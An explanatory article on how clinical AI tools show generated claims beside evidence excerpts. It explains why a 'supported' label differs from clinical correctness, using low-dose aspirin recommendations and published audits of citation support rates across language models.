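# Showing clinicians AI-generated claims with evidence excerpts: what "supported" means and where it misleads

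## How clinical AI tools display a claim with its evidence

Many AI tools for clinicians now show evidence beside the statements they generate. When a doctor asks about a drug or opens a summary of a patient's history, the statements come with links to passages from a clinical guideline, a research paper or the patient's own record. The doctor can use these passages to check the statements, which are written by a large language model, a program that composes sentences from patterns it learned in training and sometimes produces fluent but false ones. Some tools also indicate whether the passage supports the statement.

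A "supported" verdict concerns only the supplied evidence, meaning the documents or passages the system checked the statement against. Whether the statement is correct, meaning that it is true and applies to this patient now, is a separate question.

### The parts of the display

A claim is one checkable clinical statement in the tool's output. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had fourteen language models answer questions from four American guidelines on cardiovascular prevention, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. One model, Claude Opus 5, wrote that a patient should receive advice about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, beginning in week 12 of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. That sentence gives a drug, a dose, a starting week and a purpose, and a source could support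 three of these without the fourth, but Zhang and colleagues treat the whole sentence as one claim. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built an interface for researchers reading scientific papers rather than for clinicians. It breaks an answer into smaller claims and matches each one to evidence separately.

A citation marker, either a small number or a link, usually follows the claim. Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, instead made every sentence of their chart summary clickable. In both designs, the click leads to the evidence excerpt, the passage that the tool offers as the claim's backing. For the aspirin claim, the excerpt was a line of guideline text that advises counselling about 81 mg of aspirin a day to reduce the risk of preeclampsia but does not mention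 a starting week.

The provenance line records where the excerpt comes from. Citations in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Healthcare* give a source's title, journal, authors and publication date. For a patient's chart, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) lists each note's identifier, type and encounter date. Physicians who tried its summaries also wanted to know who had written the information, because that affects how far to believe it. A diagnosis in a cardiologist's letter may deserve more weight than the same diagnosis in a hurried triage note.

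The last element is the support status, which not every system has. Zhang and colleagues sort claims into fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted, and the aspirin sentence counts as partially supported. Parambath and colleagues use only two labels, "verified" and "unverified".

Other labels look much like a support status but mean something else. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search engine for clinicians, puts the tags "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research" on entries in its reference list (*Why Was This Source Cited?*). OpenEvidence (2026) later added EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the published research behind an answer. It builds on GRADE, a framework that guideline bodies use to rate confidence in a body of research. All of these labels describe the source, so a large, careful trial in a famous journal can carry every one of them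 and still not support the sentence that cites it.

### Medical questions and patient charts

Clinicians see these displays in two main settings. In one, they ask a medical question and the evidence comes from published material. Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers* describes UpToDate Expert AI, which draws only on UpToDate, the company's expert-written clinical reference. Inline sources link particular statements in the answer to UpToDate topics, and a side panel shows the supporting content, so the clinician can read it without leaving the conversation. ChatGPT for Healthcare searches more widely, across peer-reviewed studies, guidelines and public health sources.

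In the other setting, the claims are about one patient, and the evidence is what earlier clinicians wrote about them. Oracle gives the example of a doctor who asks its Chart Review Agent, "Has the patient ever had a rash from penicillin?" The agent searches the electronic record and answers with links to the sources it used. Hospitals build such tools too. The University of Pennsylvania's *Chart Hero* was in testing in January 2026. It gathers information from notes, images and scanned documents, and its citations link to them.

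Some products now do both kinds of work. Abridge's *One clinical Assistant for your whole care team* describes an assistant that summarizes changes in a patient's chart and answers clinical questions, with cited sources one tap away. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) announces that the company's healthcare product can read authorized charts in Epic, a widely used record system, and point to the supporting entries.

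Clinicians have to check the two kinds of evidence differently. A guideline passage describes a population, so the clinician has to decide whether the patient belongs to it. A chart note is about the right person but may be old or conflict with another note. Verma and colleagues point out that a record can contain hundreds or thousands of notes of varying reliability. Parambath and colleagues add that clinicians often first learn about a patient from a summary of years of records. A clinician in that position cannot easily tell a rare but true detail from an error, whereas one reading an AI draft of a visit that just ended can check it against memory.

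A single answer can need both kinds of evidence. Microsoft's sample questions for Information Assist, which brings outside references into its Dragon Copilot software, include whether "this patient" should be screened for lung cancer. To support a "yes", a display would need a guideline passage with the criteria and a chart passage with the patient's age and smoking history. A link to the guideline alone would not show that the patient meets the criteria.

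### From question to cited answer

Many tools of this kind use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenEvidence as a RAG tool. The process has three steps and an optional fourth, and each can fail in its own ways.

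The first step is to retrieve the relevant guideline text. Zhang and colleagues divided their guidelines into sections and had a language model summarize each in about 250 characters. A second model then read the summaries and picked the sections most relevant to a question. The researchers had generated each question from a known section, so they could count how often the search returned that section. A conventional keyword search that returned three sections found it for 63.5% of questions. The best model-guided search, which used Claude Sonnet 5, found it for 93.2% while returning about four sections. These rates somewhat understate how well the searches worked, because another section may answer a question just as well and still count as a miss. Returning more sections helps (keyword search rose to 80.6% with ten) but gives the answering model more text to read.

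When retrieval fails, the later steps use the wrong material. In Microsoft's example, a user asks about the symptoms of diabetes and the system fetches passages about lupus. Retrieval can also miss evidence because the search is limited. Information Assist searches only sources that the user has enabled, takes the top three sites and does not search PDFs that websites link to, although many guidelines are distributed as PDFs. Chart summaries are similarly limited by which notes are used. Verma and colleagues summarized the histories of heart failure patients from recent discharge summaries, primary care notes and outpatient cardiology notes, so a fact that appeared only in another kind of note could not reach the summary.

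The model then generates the answer and may add things from its training that the retrieved text does not contain. Microsoft calls such an answer ungrounded, for example when a model asked about diabetes lists symptoms that are not in the source it should rely on. The added symptoms may be real, so Microsoft assesses groundedness and accuracy separately. Models can also leave things out. To control the writing, Verma and colleagues split it into two stages. A model first extracts items on a fixed list for heart failure, such as measurements of how well the heart pumps and their dates, and then turns the extracts into prose. If the extraction misses an item, the summary lacks it too, and a display that only attaches evidence to claims won't show the omission. PaperTrail, unusually, also marks claims in the source papers that the answer omitted.

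Next, the system attaches the evidence, which designers have done in different ways. Zhang and colleagues told their models to cite sources while writing the answer, putting a section identifier and a short verbatim quote after each clinical claim. GLM-4.7-Flash sometimes gave no citation at all, Claude Haiku 4.5 added recaps without sources, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put its citations at the end of the answer, where a reader cannot tell which sentence each one supports. A program can catch quotes that don't match the source by comparing the two texts, and the share of quotes that passed this check ranged from 66.2% for GPT-4.1 mini to 100% for Claude Opus 5. The check ignored formatting differences and allowed an ellipsis in the middle of a quote, which is reasonable, though an ellipsis can also leave out a condition or an exception.

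Parambath and colleagues' software looks for evidence after the summary has been written. It converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares each summary sentence with every sentence in the source note, and links it to the single closest match. When a summary sentence condenses several lines of the note, the clinician sees only the closest match and not the other lines that support it.

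Some systems finish by checking each claim against its excerpt. Zhang and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that receives only the question, the claim and the quotes, then picks one of the four verdicts. It can misread a quote, and it cannot detect that a newer guideline has replaced the one quoted. Parambath and colleagues have no separate judge. Their system counts a summary sentence as "verified" if its similarity to the best match is at least 0.70 on a scale whose maximum is 1. They chose that figure through internal clinical review and state that it is not a validated statistical threshold. High similarity also does not guarantee support. A score of this kind may rate "allergic to penicillin" and "not allergic to penicillin" as close because they share a topic and most of their words, even though they contradict each other.

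### How finely a citation points

Citations differ in how much text they point to. The shorter the passage, the less the clinician has to search.

| Grain | What the clinician sees | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document | A link to a paper, a web page or a full clinical note | Find the relevant passage, then judge whether it backs the claim |
| Section | A guideline chapter or a reference topic | Read through the section for the relevant lines, then judge |
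| Sentence | One highlighted sentence within its source | Judge the sentence and look at the lines around it |
| Verbatim quote | The source's exact words beside the claim | Judge the quote, and open the source if context might change its meaning |

Finding the supporting sentence in a chart can take a long time, because it may be in the middle of a note several pages long. To shorten the search, Parambath and colleagues built an interface in which a click opens the note, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it. Verma and colleagues put their references at the foot of the summary, and physicians asked for references that would appear when they hovered over the text, so that they wouldn't have to scroll down each time.

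A short excerpt can leave out context the reader needs. A quoted recommendation may have an exception in the next paragraph, and a highlighted line in a note may report what a relative said or what a doctor suspected and later ruled out. Highlighting the line inside the open document keeps the neighbouring lines on the screen. A quote on its own is quicker to read, but the reader depends on the person or software that chose where to cut it.

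In every row of the table, the clinician has to make the final judgement. Perceived support is the clinician's view of whether an excerpt backs a claim. Clinicians can see support that isn't there or miss support that is. Zhang and colleagues, citing earlier research on AI search engines, warn that readers often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof, which gives them a false sense of validation.

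### Why tools show evidence at all

Clinicians are responsible for how they use an AI tool's answer. Microsoft tells users of Information Assist to apply professional judgement and not to base decisions solely on its output, and OpenAI likewise says that final decisions stay with the clinician. These terms leave the checking to clinicians, who may have only minutes for a patient. Verma and colleagues describe how reviewing a chart by hand means moving back and forth between screens, and a tool that required a new search of the record for every sentence would save little of that effort. An excerpt beside the claim makes a quick check possible. It also lets clinicians open the evidence for a surprising allergy and skip it for a routine blood pressure.

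Clinicians may not check the evidence they are shown. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Showing the evidence should counter this bias by making errors easier to catch, but a hurried reader may also see the citations and assume that someone has already checked the claim.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit AI-written text, once with PaperTrail and once with ordinary source citations. Participants trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, which showed them which claims lacked support. Yet they relied on its text as much as they did with ordinary citations, judging by how little of it they changed. The team attributed this largely to time pressure and the mental effort of revising. The participants were scientists working on scholarly texts, so clinicians may behave differently, but time pressure is common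 in hospitals too.

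## What "supported" asserts and how it differs from "correct"

A support status depends only on the claim and the supplied evidence. If neither changes, the status should be the same for any patient and in any year. Correctness depends on the claim, the patient and the date. A statement about aspirin can be right for one person and wrong for another, and it can stop being right when a new trial comes out. Zhang and colleagues, who graded claims only against quotes, warn that a fully supported claim may still be incorrect, incomplete or unsafe, for instance because its source is out of date. They add that a claim may be correct even if its quote does not fully support it.

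The word "hallucination" often leaves unclear whether output is unsupported or incorrect. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* defines it as output that the source materials do not support. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* uses it for statements that are incorrect and contradict established knowledge. A true statement missing from the retrieved text is a hallucination under the first definition but not the second. Anyone comparing the hallucination rates of two products therefore needs to know which definition each rate uses.

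*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's context and intended action. A support status covers only the second question.

### One patient and two recommendations

A 62-year-old man has never had a heart attack or stroke, has no unusual risk of bleeding, and does not take aspirin. His doctor estimates that he has a 15% chance of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years, and asks an AI tool whether the man should start taking a low daily dose of aspirin. Aspirin makes clots less likely but bleeding more likely. Doctors call this use primary prevention because it aims to prevent a first event.

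The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an independent panel that advises on preventive care for people without symptoms, has changed its advice on aspirin. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) left the decision to the individual for people aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%. Its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) advised against starting aspirin at 60 or over. By then the USPSTF had results from a new trial in older adults. It had also stopped counting a reduction in colorectal cancer as a benefit of aspirin, because longer follow-up had cast doubt on that effect.

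Suppose the tool writes, "The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient." The 2016 recommendation fully supports that claim, but the 2022 recommendation contradicts it. The claim is out of date whichever document is shown beside it.

A true claim can also lack support from the excerpt shown with it. The tool might also write that daily aspirin would raise the man's risk of gastrointestinal bleeding. In 2022, the Task Force pooled ten trials and found 58% more major gastrointestinal bleeding with low-dose aspirin, so its passage on harms supports the claim. Its one-sentence recommendation against starting aspirin does not support the claim, because it does not mention bleeding. The table shows both claims beside both kinds of excerpt.

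| | Claim is correct in December 2026 | Claim is incorrect in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "Daily aspirin would raise his risk of gastrointestinal bleeding", beside the 2022 passage on harms | "The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient", beside the 2016 recommendation |
| Not supported | The same claim about bleeding, beside the 2022 recommendation alone | The same claim about the Task Force, beside the 2022 recommendation, which contradicts it |

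A doctor who reads "supported" as "correct" may start a drug that the Task Force now advises against starting (top right cell). The same misreading leads the doctor to discount a true warning because the tool attached the wrong passage to it (bottom left cell).

### Supplying another document

The tool may retrieve both recommendations. An LLM judge then has one passage that supports the claim and one that contradicts it, and without dates it cannot tell which is current. On the web page for the 2016 recommendation, a banner above the text marks it as out of date and names its replacement, but an excerpt that contains only the recommendation omits the banner. A provenance line with the year would show the doctor that the text is old, but not that the Task Force has replaced it.

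A more recent document does not always settle the matter. The 2022 recommendation contradicts the claim "Starting aspirin is an option for this patient," which does not mention the Task Force. But in June 2026 the American College of Cardiology published a statement on drugs of this type that also covers aspirin for primary prevention (ACC, 2026). According to Guideline Central's (2026) list of the recommendations, low-dose aspirin "might be considered" for adults aged 40 to 70 who have a higher cardiovascular risk and no increased risk of bleeding. With that statement in the evidence, the claim is supported again.

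The cardiologists are a separate body from the Task Force, so their advice did not replace the Task Force's. Their own position was already much the same when the Task Force published in 2022. The four guidelines that Zhang and colleagues used include the cardiologists' 2019 guideline on prevention but no Task Force document, so a check against those four would probably not reveal that the two bodies disagree.

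The Task Force's own modelling suggests that two expert panels can reach different conclusions because the effects of aspirin are small. For men who start aspirin in their sixties with a ten-year risk of 15%, the model estimated a lifetime loss of 2.2 years of life per 1,000 men, with an uncertainty range that includes zero, but a gain of 8.3 quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. A support status cannot show which panel's conclusion is correct.

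Correctness also depends on facts about the patient that no guideline contains, and even a risk estimate can be disputed. The Task Force still leaves the decision about aspirin to the individual at ages 40 to 59 if the ten-year risk is at least 10%, and it refers doctors to older equations for estimating that risk. Halsey (2025), in *Low-Dose Aspirin May be Widely Overused for CVD Prevention*, reports that when Sayed and colleagues applied the newer PREVENT equations to survey data on Americans of that age, 85.9% of the people who reached 10% with the older equations no longer did. A claim that a particular 55-year-old meets the threshold could therefore be correct with one set of equations and incorrect with the other, even with the same guideline sentence shown as evidence.

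The US Preventive Services Task Force held no meeting on recommendations between March 2025 and November 2026, according to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), so it has had little chance to respond to new research. Even its latest recommendation on a topic can therefore be out of date.

### Changing the excerpt

A tool can also show a misleading passage from a relevant document. The Task Force's 2016 advice for ages 60 to 69 included the sentence "Adults who develop CVD [cardiovascular disease] should use aspirin, as directed by their clinician". This applies to people who have already had a heart attack, a stroke or another sign of the disease. But it appears under the 62-year-old's age group, so a search for his age and "aspirin" could easily return it. Beside the claim "This patient should take aspirin", it looks like strong backing.

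It is wrong-entity evidence, a genuine passage about one population used to back a claim about another. A judge can detect the mismatch only if it has the information that the man has no cardiovascular disease. Zhang and colleagues' judge has no access to a chart, so it could miss the mismatch if the doctor's question left out his history.

Cutting a passage in the wrong place can have a similar effect. In 2022 the Task Force wrote that people who are not at increased risk of bleeding and are willing to take aspirin daily "are more likely to benefit". The man fits that description, but the preceding sentences limit the advice to ages 40 to 59. If the tool shows only that sentence, the quote is misleading even though it is accurate.

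The web preview of NEJM Clinician's summary of the 2026 cardiology statement shows how easily this can happen. The visible text states that low-dose aspirin "is recommended" to prevent a first event in people between 40 and 70, and then breaks off. A tool that could read only the preview could not show any conditions about cardiovascular or bleeding risk. It would also have "is recommended" where Guideline Central's list has the much weaker "might be considered".

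Zhang and colleagues use "scope inflation" for a claim that covers a wider population than its quote, and "strength inflation" for a claim that makes a recommendation firmer than its quote does. Their judge can detect both because the quote still contains the limit that the claim dropped. If the quote also leaves out a limit stated in the source, it matches the claim, and the judge has no basis for withholding full support.

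A single word can limit what a recommendation supports. The 2022 recommendation is against *initiating* aspirin, so if the man had been taking it since he was 52, it would not support the claim that he should now stop. The Task Force explains that people who qualified for aspirin at a younger age usually have a higher risk by their sixties than people who first qualify then, so they may gain more from continuing than the others would from starting. It suggests that they consider stopping at around 75.

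### Label schemes

*Decide less, communicate more* (Joseph, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares earlier collections of health claims that researchers assembled for automated fact-checking. Several of these use three labels, which amount to supported, contradicted and not addressed. The main difference from Zhang and colleagues' four-label scheme is that a three-label scheme has no label for partial support.

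Adding a dose to the earlier claim shows the effect: "The Task Force leaves the decision to start aspirin at 62 to the patient, at a dose of 81 mg a day."

| Supplied excerpt | Four-way label | Three-way label |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 recommendation for ages 60 to 69, with the 2016 passage on dosage | Fully supported | Supported |
| 2016 recommendation for ages 60 to 69 alone, which gives no dose | Partially supported | Supported or not addressed, depending on the rule |
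| 2016 sentence about adults who develop cardiovascular disease | Not supported | Not addressed |
| 2022 recommendation for ages 60 and over | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The second row shows why a scheme needs a rule for assigning labels as well as the labels themselves. If every detail must have support, the missing dose means the claim can't be labeled "supported", but if any one source supporting the main point is enough, it can. The label also depends on the rule when sources conflict. With both the 2016 and 2022 recommendations in the evidence, an "any source" rule still yields "supported", while a rule that gives priority to conflicts yields "contradicted".

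It also matters whether the judge reads the excerpts together. The 2016 recommendation and the 2016 passage on dosage each support only part of the claim, but together they support all of it. Zhang and colleagues give their judge all the quotes for a claim at once. They report a strict rate, which counts only full support, and a lenient rate, which also counts partial support. For Claude Opus 5, the strict rate was 37.8% of cited claims and the lenient rate was 99.7%, so a published rate is hard to interpret without knowing how support was counted.

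Neither rule suits every purpose, because a strict rule flags many claims over harmless additions and a lenient one can let an invented dose through. A reader who sees the label "partially supported" can't tell whether the unsupported part is a harmless addition or an invented dose. Zhang and colleagues use the label both when a quote omits a minor detail and when it covers a narrower group of patients than the claim, though the second is often more serious.

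Other schemes grade whether claims are true. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, a language model had to choose among "false", "mostly-false", "half-true", "true" and "uncertain". On a screen, "half-true" resembles "partially supported", but it implies that some of the claim is false, while a partially supported claim may be entirely true.

### When the evidence is a patient's chart

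For a claim about a patient's history, "supported" means only that a note contains the statement. Suppose a doctor wrote "possible previous heart attack" in a 62-year-old man's chart after an unclear heart tracing, and later tests ruled it out. That note fully supports a summary that mentions a possible previous heart attack, but the summary could lead the next doctor to treat him as if he already had heart disease, and the advice on aspirin is different for patients who do.

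AI tools now write some of these notes, so one model's error can become the evidence for another model's summary. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with records of 300 hospital admissions. A language model rewrote a passage in an existing note to add a diagnosis that was absent from the record, worded as an unresolved possibility. A second model then summarized the hospital stay twice, from notes with the added diagnosis and from otherwise identical notes without it.

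The insertion caused 24.6% of the summaries to mention the added diagnosis when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and 16.1% when it was unrelated. The wording nearly always stayed tentative in the summaries, and the usual quality scores did not reveal the problem.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the insertions were possibilities the record did not support. Seven of those 14 appeared in the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The numbers are small, and the researchers planted the errors in records from before AI-written notes, so the results do not show how often this happens in hospitals. Liu and colleagues did not test an evidence display, but in such a display, clicking the sentence would open the altered note, where the doctor would find the diagnosis.

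### Support and certainty of evidence

A support status also doesn't reflect the quality of the research behind an excerpt. The GRADE framework rates the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, taking into account how well researchers ran the studies, whether the results agree, how precise they are and how directly they apply to the question. Assigning a support status requires only comparing the claim with the excerpt, so one weak study can fully support a claim that describes its result.

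In the USPSTF's 2022 review, the claim that aspirin lowers the risk of a non-fatal heart attack rests on 11 trials with 134,470 participants. The claim that deaths from colorectal cancer were more common with aspirin in a trial of older adults rests on that trial alone. The odds of such a death were 74% higher with aspirin, with an uncertainty range of 2% to 195% higher, and the Task Force did not regard the finding as firm evidence of harm. Both claims would still receive the same "fully supported" label.

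The review also describes a trial in women that found fewer cases of colorectal cancer with aspirin after 17.5 years, although the effect did not last to 26 years. A tool could quote either trial accurately, and readers would get opposite impressions depending on which one it quoted. If the tool wrote that aspirin *causes* deaths from colorectal cancer, the claim would no longer be fully supported, because it would turn an association into a cause, which Zhang and colleagues call a causal upgrade.

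A certainty rating helps with this problem but does not replace checking the date. In 2016 the USPSTF concluded "with moderate certainty" that aspirin's benefits slightly outweighed its harms at ages 60 to 69. In 2022 it concluded, also with moderate certainty, that starting aspirin at 60 or older had no net benefit. A display that labeled each excerpt "moderate certainty" would show the doctor of the 62-year-old the same label on opposite advice.

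### Whether a medical claim can have a single verdict

Joseph and colleagues argue that it is often hard to give a medical claim a single verdict. They took claims from Reddit posts about health conditions and used software to retrieve ten summaries of randomized trials for each claim. Clinical experts judged how relevant each trial was, then gave one verdict based only on the supplied trials and, if they wished, another that drew on their own experience. The two verdicts roughly match the distinction between support and correctness.

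Five experts each judged five claims in the final round, after several meetings to refine the instructions. In 20 of the 25 judgements, the expert found no relevant trial. Some claims involved no treatment that a trial could test, and others described a combination of patient and treatment so specific that nobody is likely to study it. Some treatments would be unethical to test.

Many claims were vague as well. One person with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) wrote about herbs for "regulating the cycle", which some experts took to mean easing menstrual symptoms and others took to mean skipping menstruation. The person hoped that regulating it would make their ADHD medication work better. The experts considered this idea mistaken but disagreed about whether the verdict should take that into account. Experts could disagree even when a claim was clear. For example, pineapple juice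 may help with sinus problems but does not work within days, and an expert could reasonably call a claim that it works that quickly either a small inaccuracy or a dangerous falsehood.

The five experts' agreement on the verdict from the supplied trials had a kappa of 0.124, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This understates how much they agreed, since all five gave the same verdict on three of the five claims. Four-fifths of the judgements carried the same label, so chance alone would produce agreement about two-thirds of the time, and even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. When the experts could add their own clinical opinion, kappa fell to −0.184, but five claims are too few to read much into the difference.

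Joseph and colleagues conclude that a fact-checking system should hold a conversation with the person, asking what they mean, guiding them towards a question that research can answer, and declining to give a verdict when there is no evidence. They also want it to present a range of expert views, because their experts often accepted one another's written explanations even when they had chosen different labels.

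These are good reasons not to label a claim "true" or "false", but weaker reasons not to give it a support status. The Reddit claims came from laypeople, and the experts had to combine ten trials that mostly did not fit the claim. Assigning a support status only requires comparing one sentence, usually more precise than a Reddit claim, with the passage a tool offers as evidence for it. On this task, two members of Zhang and colleagues' team labelled 70 claims separately and reached a kappa of 0.853. They had worked on the same project and so probably shared an understanding of the labels, which busy clinicians might not. Still, the result shows that people can apply support labels consistently when the evidence is fixed and the definitions are clear.

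Joseph and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. Their experts agreed fairly well on whether a trial had tested the treatment in the claim (kappa 0.714), but much less on whether it had measured the right outcome (kappa 0.200). Narrow questions about whether evidence matches a claim seem easier to settle than broad questions about whether the claim is true, though some matches are still a matter of judgement.

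Their proposal also depends on something like a support status, because a system can decline to answer for lack of evidence only if it can recognize that the evidence is missing. A label can also direct a doctor with two minutes to the one sentence in ten that most needs checking. The objection is stronger when sources conflict, because a single label hides the disagreement. For the claim that aspirin is an option for the 62-year-old, a display could instead label each document separately, showing that the Task Force contradicted the claim in 2022 and the cardiologists supported it in 2026.

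## Audits of whether cited passages support the claims beside them

Researchers audit AI tools by collecting a set of answers and checking whether the passage cited for each claim supports it. Support rates in published audits range from 13% to 99%. Some of this variation reflects real differences between models, but much of it comes from differences in what each team counted as support and who did the judging.

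### From claim to supporting quote

Zhang and colleagues published one of the most detailed audits in September 2026. A language model wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections in four guidelines, for a total of 222. One question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the topic with a patient. All fourteen models answered from the same retrieved sections, so differences in searching could not affect the comparison. Because the questions were all based on the guidelines, the guidelines usually contained the evidence needed to answer them. The researchers expect that models could do worse on questions the guidelines do not cover.

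The researchers prompted each model to write two or three short sentences, with a short verbatim quote after each claim. They then checked whether each claim had a citation, whether at least one of its quotes appeared in the cited section, and how much of the claim the matching quotes supported. The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed each check.

| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has a verbatim quote | At least partial support | Full support |
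|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 97.4% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
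| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The best models reached 72% to 78%. Small models such as GPT-4.1 mini lost many claims early, for lack of a citation or an accurate quote. Claude Opus 5 lost almost none until the last check, where its share fell from 97.7% to 37.1%. (The figure of 37.8% given earlier leaves out claims without a verbatim quote.)

GPT-4.1 mini scored low partly because each citation counted only for the nearest claim before it, and this model tends to put its citations at the end of the answer. If each citation could cover up to five claims, the share of the model's claims with a citation would rise from 49.6% to 86.3%.

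Scores also varied between runs. When the researchers repeated the whole test twice, Claude Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5%. Differences of a few points among the leading models therefore mean little, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 was large in every run.

### What the quotes left out

GLM-5.2 wrote that the preferred treatment for people with a high cardiovascular risk is a high-intensity statin, either 40–80 mg of atorvastatin or 20–40 mg of rosuvastatin, because such a drug can lower LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The passage it quoted recommends both drugs for these patients and calls their effect "high-intensity", but it gives neither the doses nor the 50% figure. Both details match the usual definition of high-intensity statin treatment, so the claim is probably correct. But a reader could not confirm them from the quote, and the judge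 rated the claim partially supported.

Zhang and colleagues sorted such shortfalls into four types. The counts below add up their results for all fourteen models.

| Failure type | What is wrong with the claim | Number of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | It adds a point that the quote does not mention | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | It makes a recommendation firmer or more certain | 293 |
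| Scope inflation | It widens the group of patients | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | It turns an association into a cause | 12 |

Additions make up 87% of the total. Contradictions were very rare: the judge found two among 7,049 claims with verbatim quotes.

The researchers then tested whether the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the model had read. They gave a language model the question, the claim and those sections, and asked it to copy any text that would support the claim. Software confirmed that the copied text appeared in those sections. For each of the fourteen models, this search found support for at least 87% of the partially supported claims that contained an unsupported addition.

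The original quotes fully supported 244 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims, and the search found the missing evidence for another 316, for a combined 85.1%. Of the other 98 claims, 54 overstated their quotes, 31 contained additions that the search did not trace to the guidelines, and 13 had no verbatim quote.

A shortfall therefore often reflects a badly chosen quote rather than a false claim. The 54 overstatements are fewer but probably matter more to patients, because changing "may be considered" to "should" can change a treatment decision. The recovery figures are less certain than the support verdicts. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human ones but describe no such comparison for the search, in which a language model decided whether the text it found was sufficient.

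Long claims explain part of Claude Opus 5's low score, because they contain more details to support. About 52% of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% for GPT-5.4. But Claude Opus 5 also scored lower on claims under 25 words, with 59.3% fully supported, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

The wording of the prompt also affected the results. It originally asked for a "SHORT" passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supports "EVERY point the claim makes", the share of quoted claims with full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 5's overall score rose from 37.1% to 54.0%. Quotes became about 27% longer, so clinicians would have more to read.

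Even a perfect score would not show that the answers were right. Zhang and colleagues state that verifiability "is distinct from clinical correctness".

### Rates per claim and rates per answer

An earlier audit, SourceCheckup, reported support rates for both individual statements and whole answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by members of the research team, describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. GPT-4 split the answers into statements and compared them with their sources, checking more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. The models are long out of date, but the difference between the two rates is still instructive.

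The best performer was a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering. About 30% of its statements had no support from any source in the answer, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. In one answer, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the patient in one direction. The source mentioned only biphasic defibrillators, which send it in both directions and use less current.

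An answer is fully supported only if every claim in it is, so the support rate is normally lower for whole answers than for individual claims. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being supported, an answer with ten claims has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of being fully supported. Answers to medical questions can easily contain that many claims. In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, the median answer split into seven separate facts. At 90% each, all seven would be supported about 48% of the time.

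Unsupported statements tend to cluster in the same answers. If SourceCheckup's answers had seven statements each, and each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 8% of answers would be fully supported. The actual figure was a little over half. One reason for the clustering is that questions differ in difficulty. When the questions came from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice, only 30% of the same model's answers were fully supported. A clinician who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the answer more carefully.

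Zhang and colleagues report support rates per claim. GPT-5.4 made about 2.4 claims per answer, so if its claims were independent, every claim would be fully supported in roughly half of its answers. For Claude Opus 5, with about three claims per answer, the share would be around 5%. Both shares would be higher if claims without full support tended to occur in the same answers.

The rate per claim is more useful to a doctor checking one dose, but a doctor who intends to act on a whole answer needs the rate per answer, which also depends on answer length.

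### How other audits count support

In *VERICITE* (Ma, Chu and Fuhr, 2026), four language models answered 500 biomedical questions from BioASQ using PubMed abstracts. When the models received three or five abstracts per question, only 27% to 41% of the citations supported the sentences they were attached to, and the rate fell further with more abstracts. Giving the models documents already known to be relevant improved the answers but did not substantially improve the citations. Zhang and colleagues also found that models could have the right text and still cite it poorly.

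This rate looks low because Ma and colleagues checked each citation separately against its sentence. A sentence that combines findings from two papers could fail both checks even if the papers together support it.

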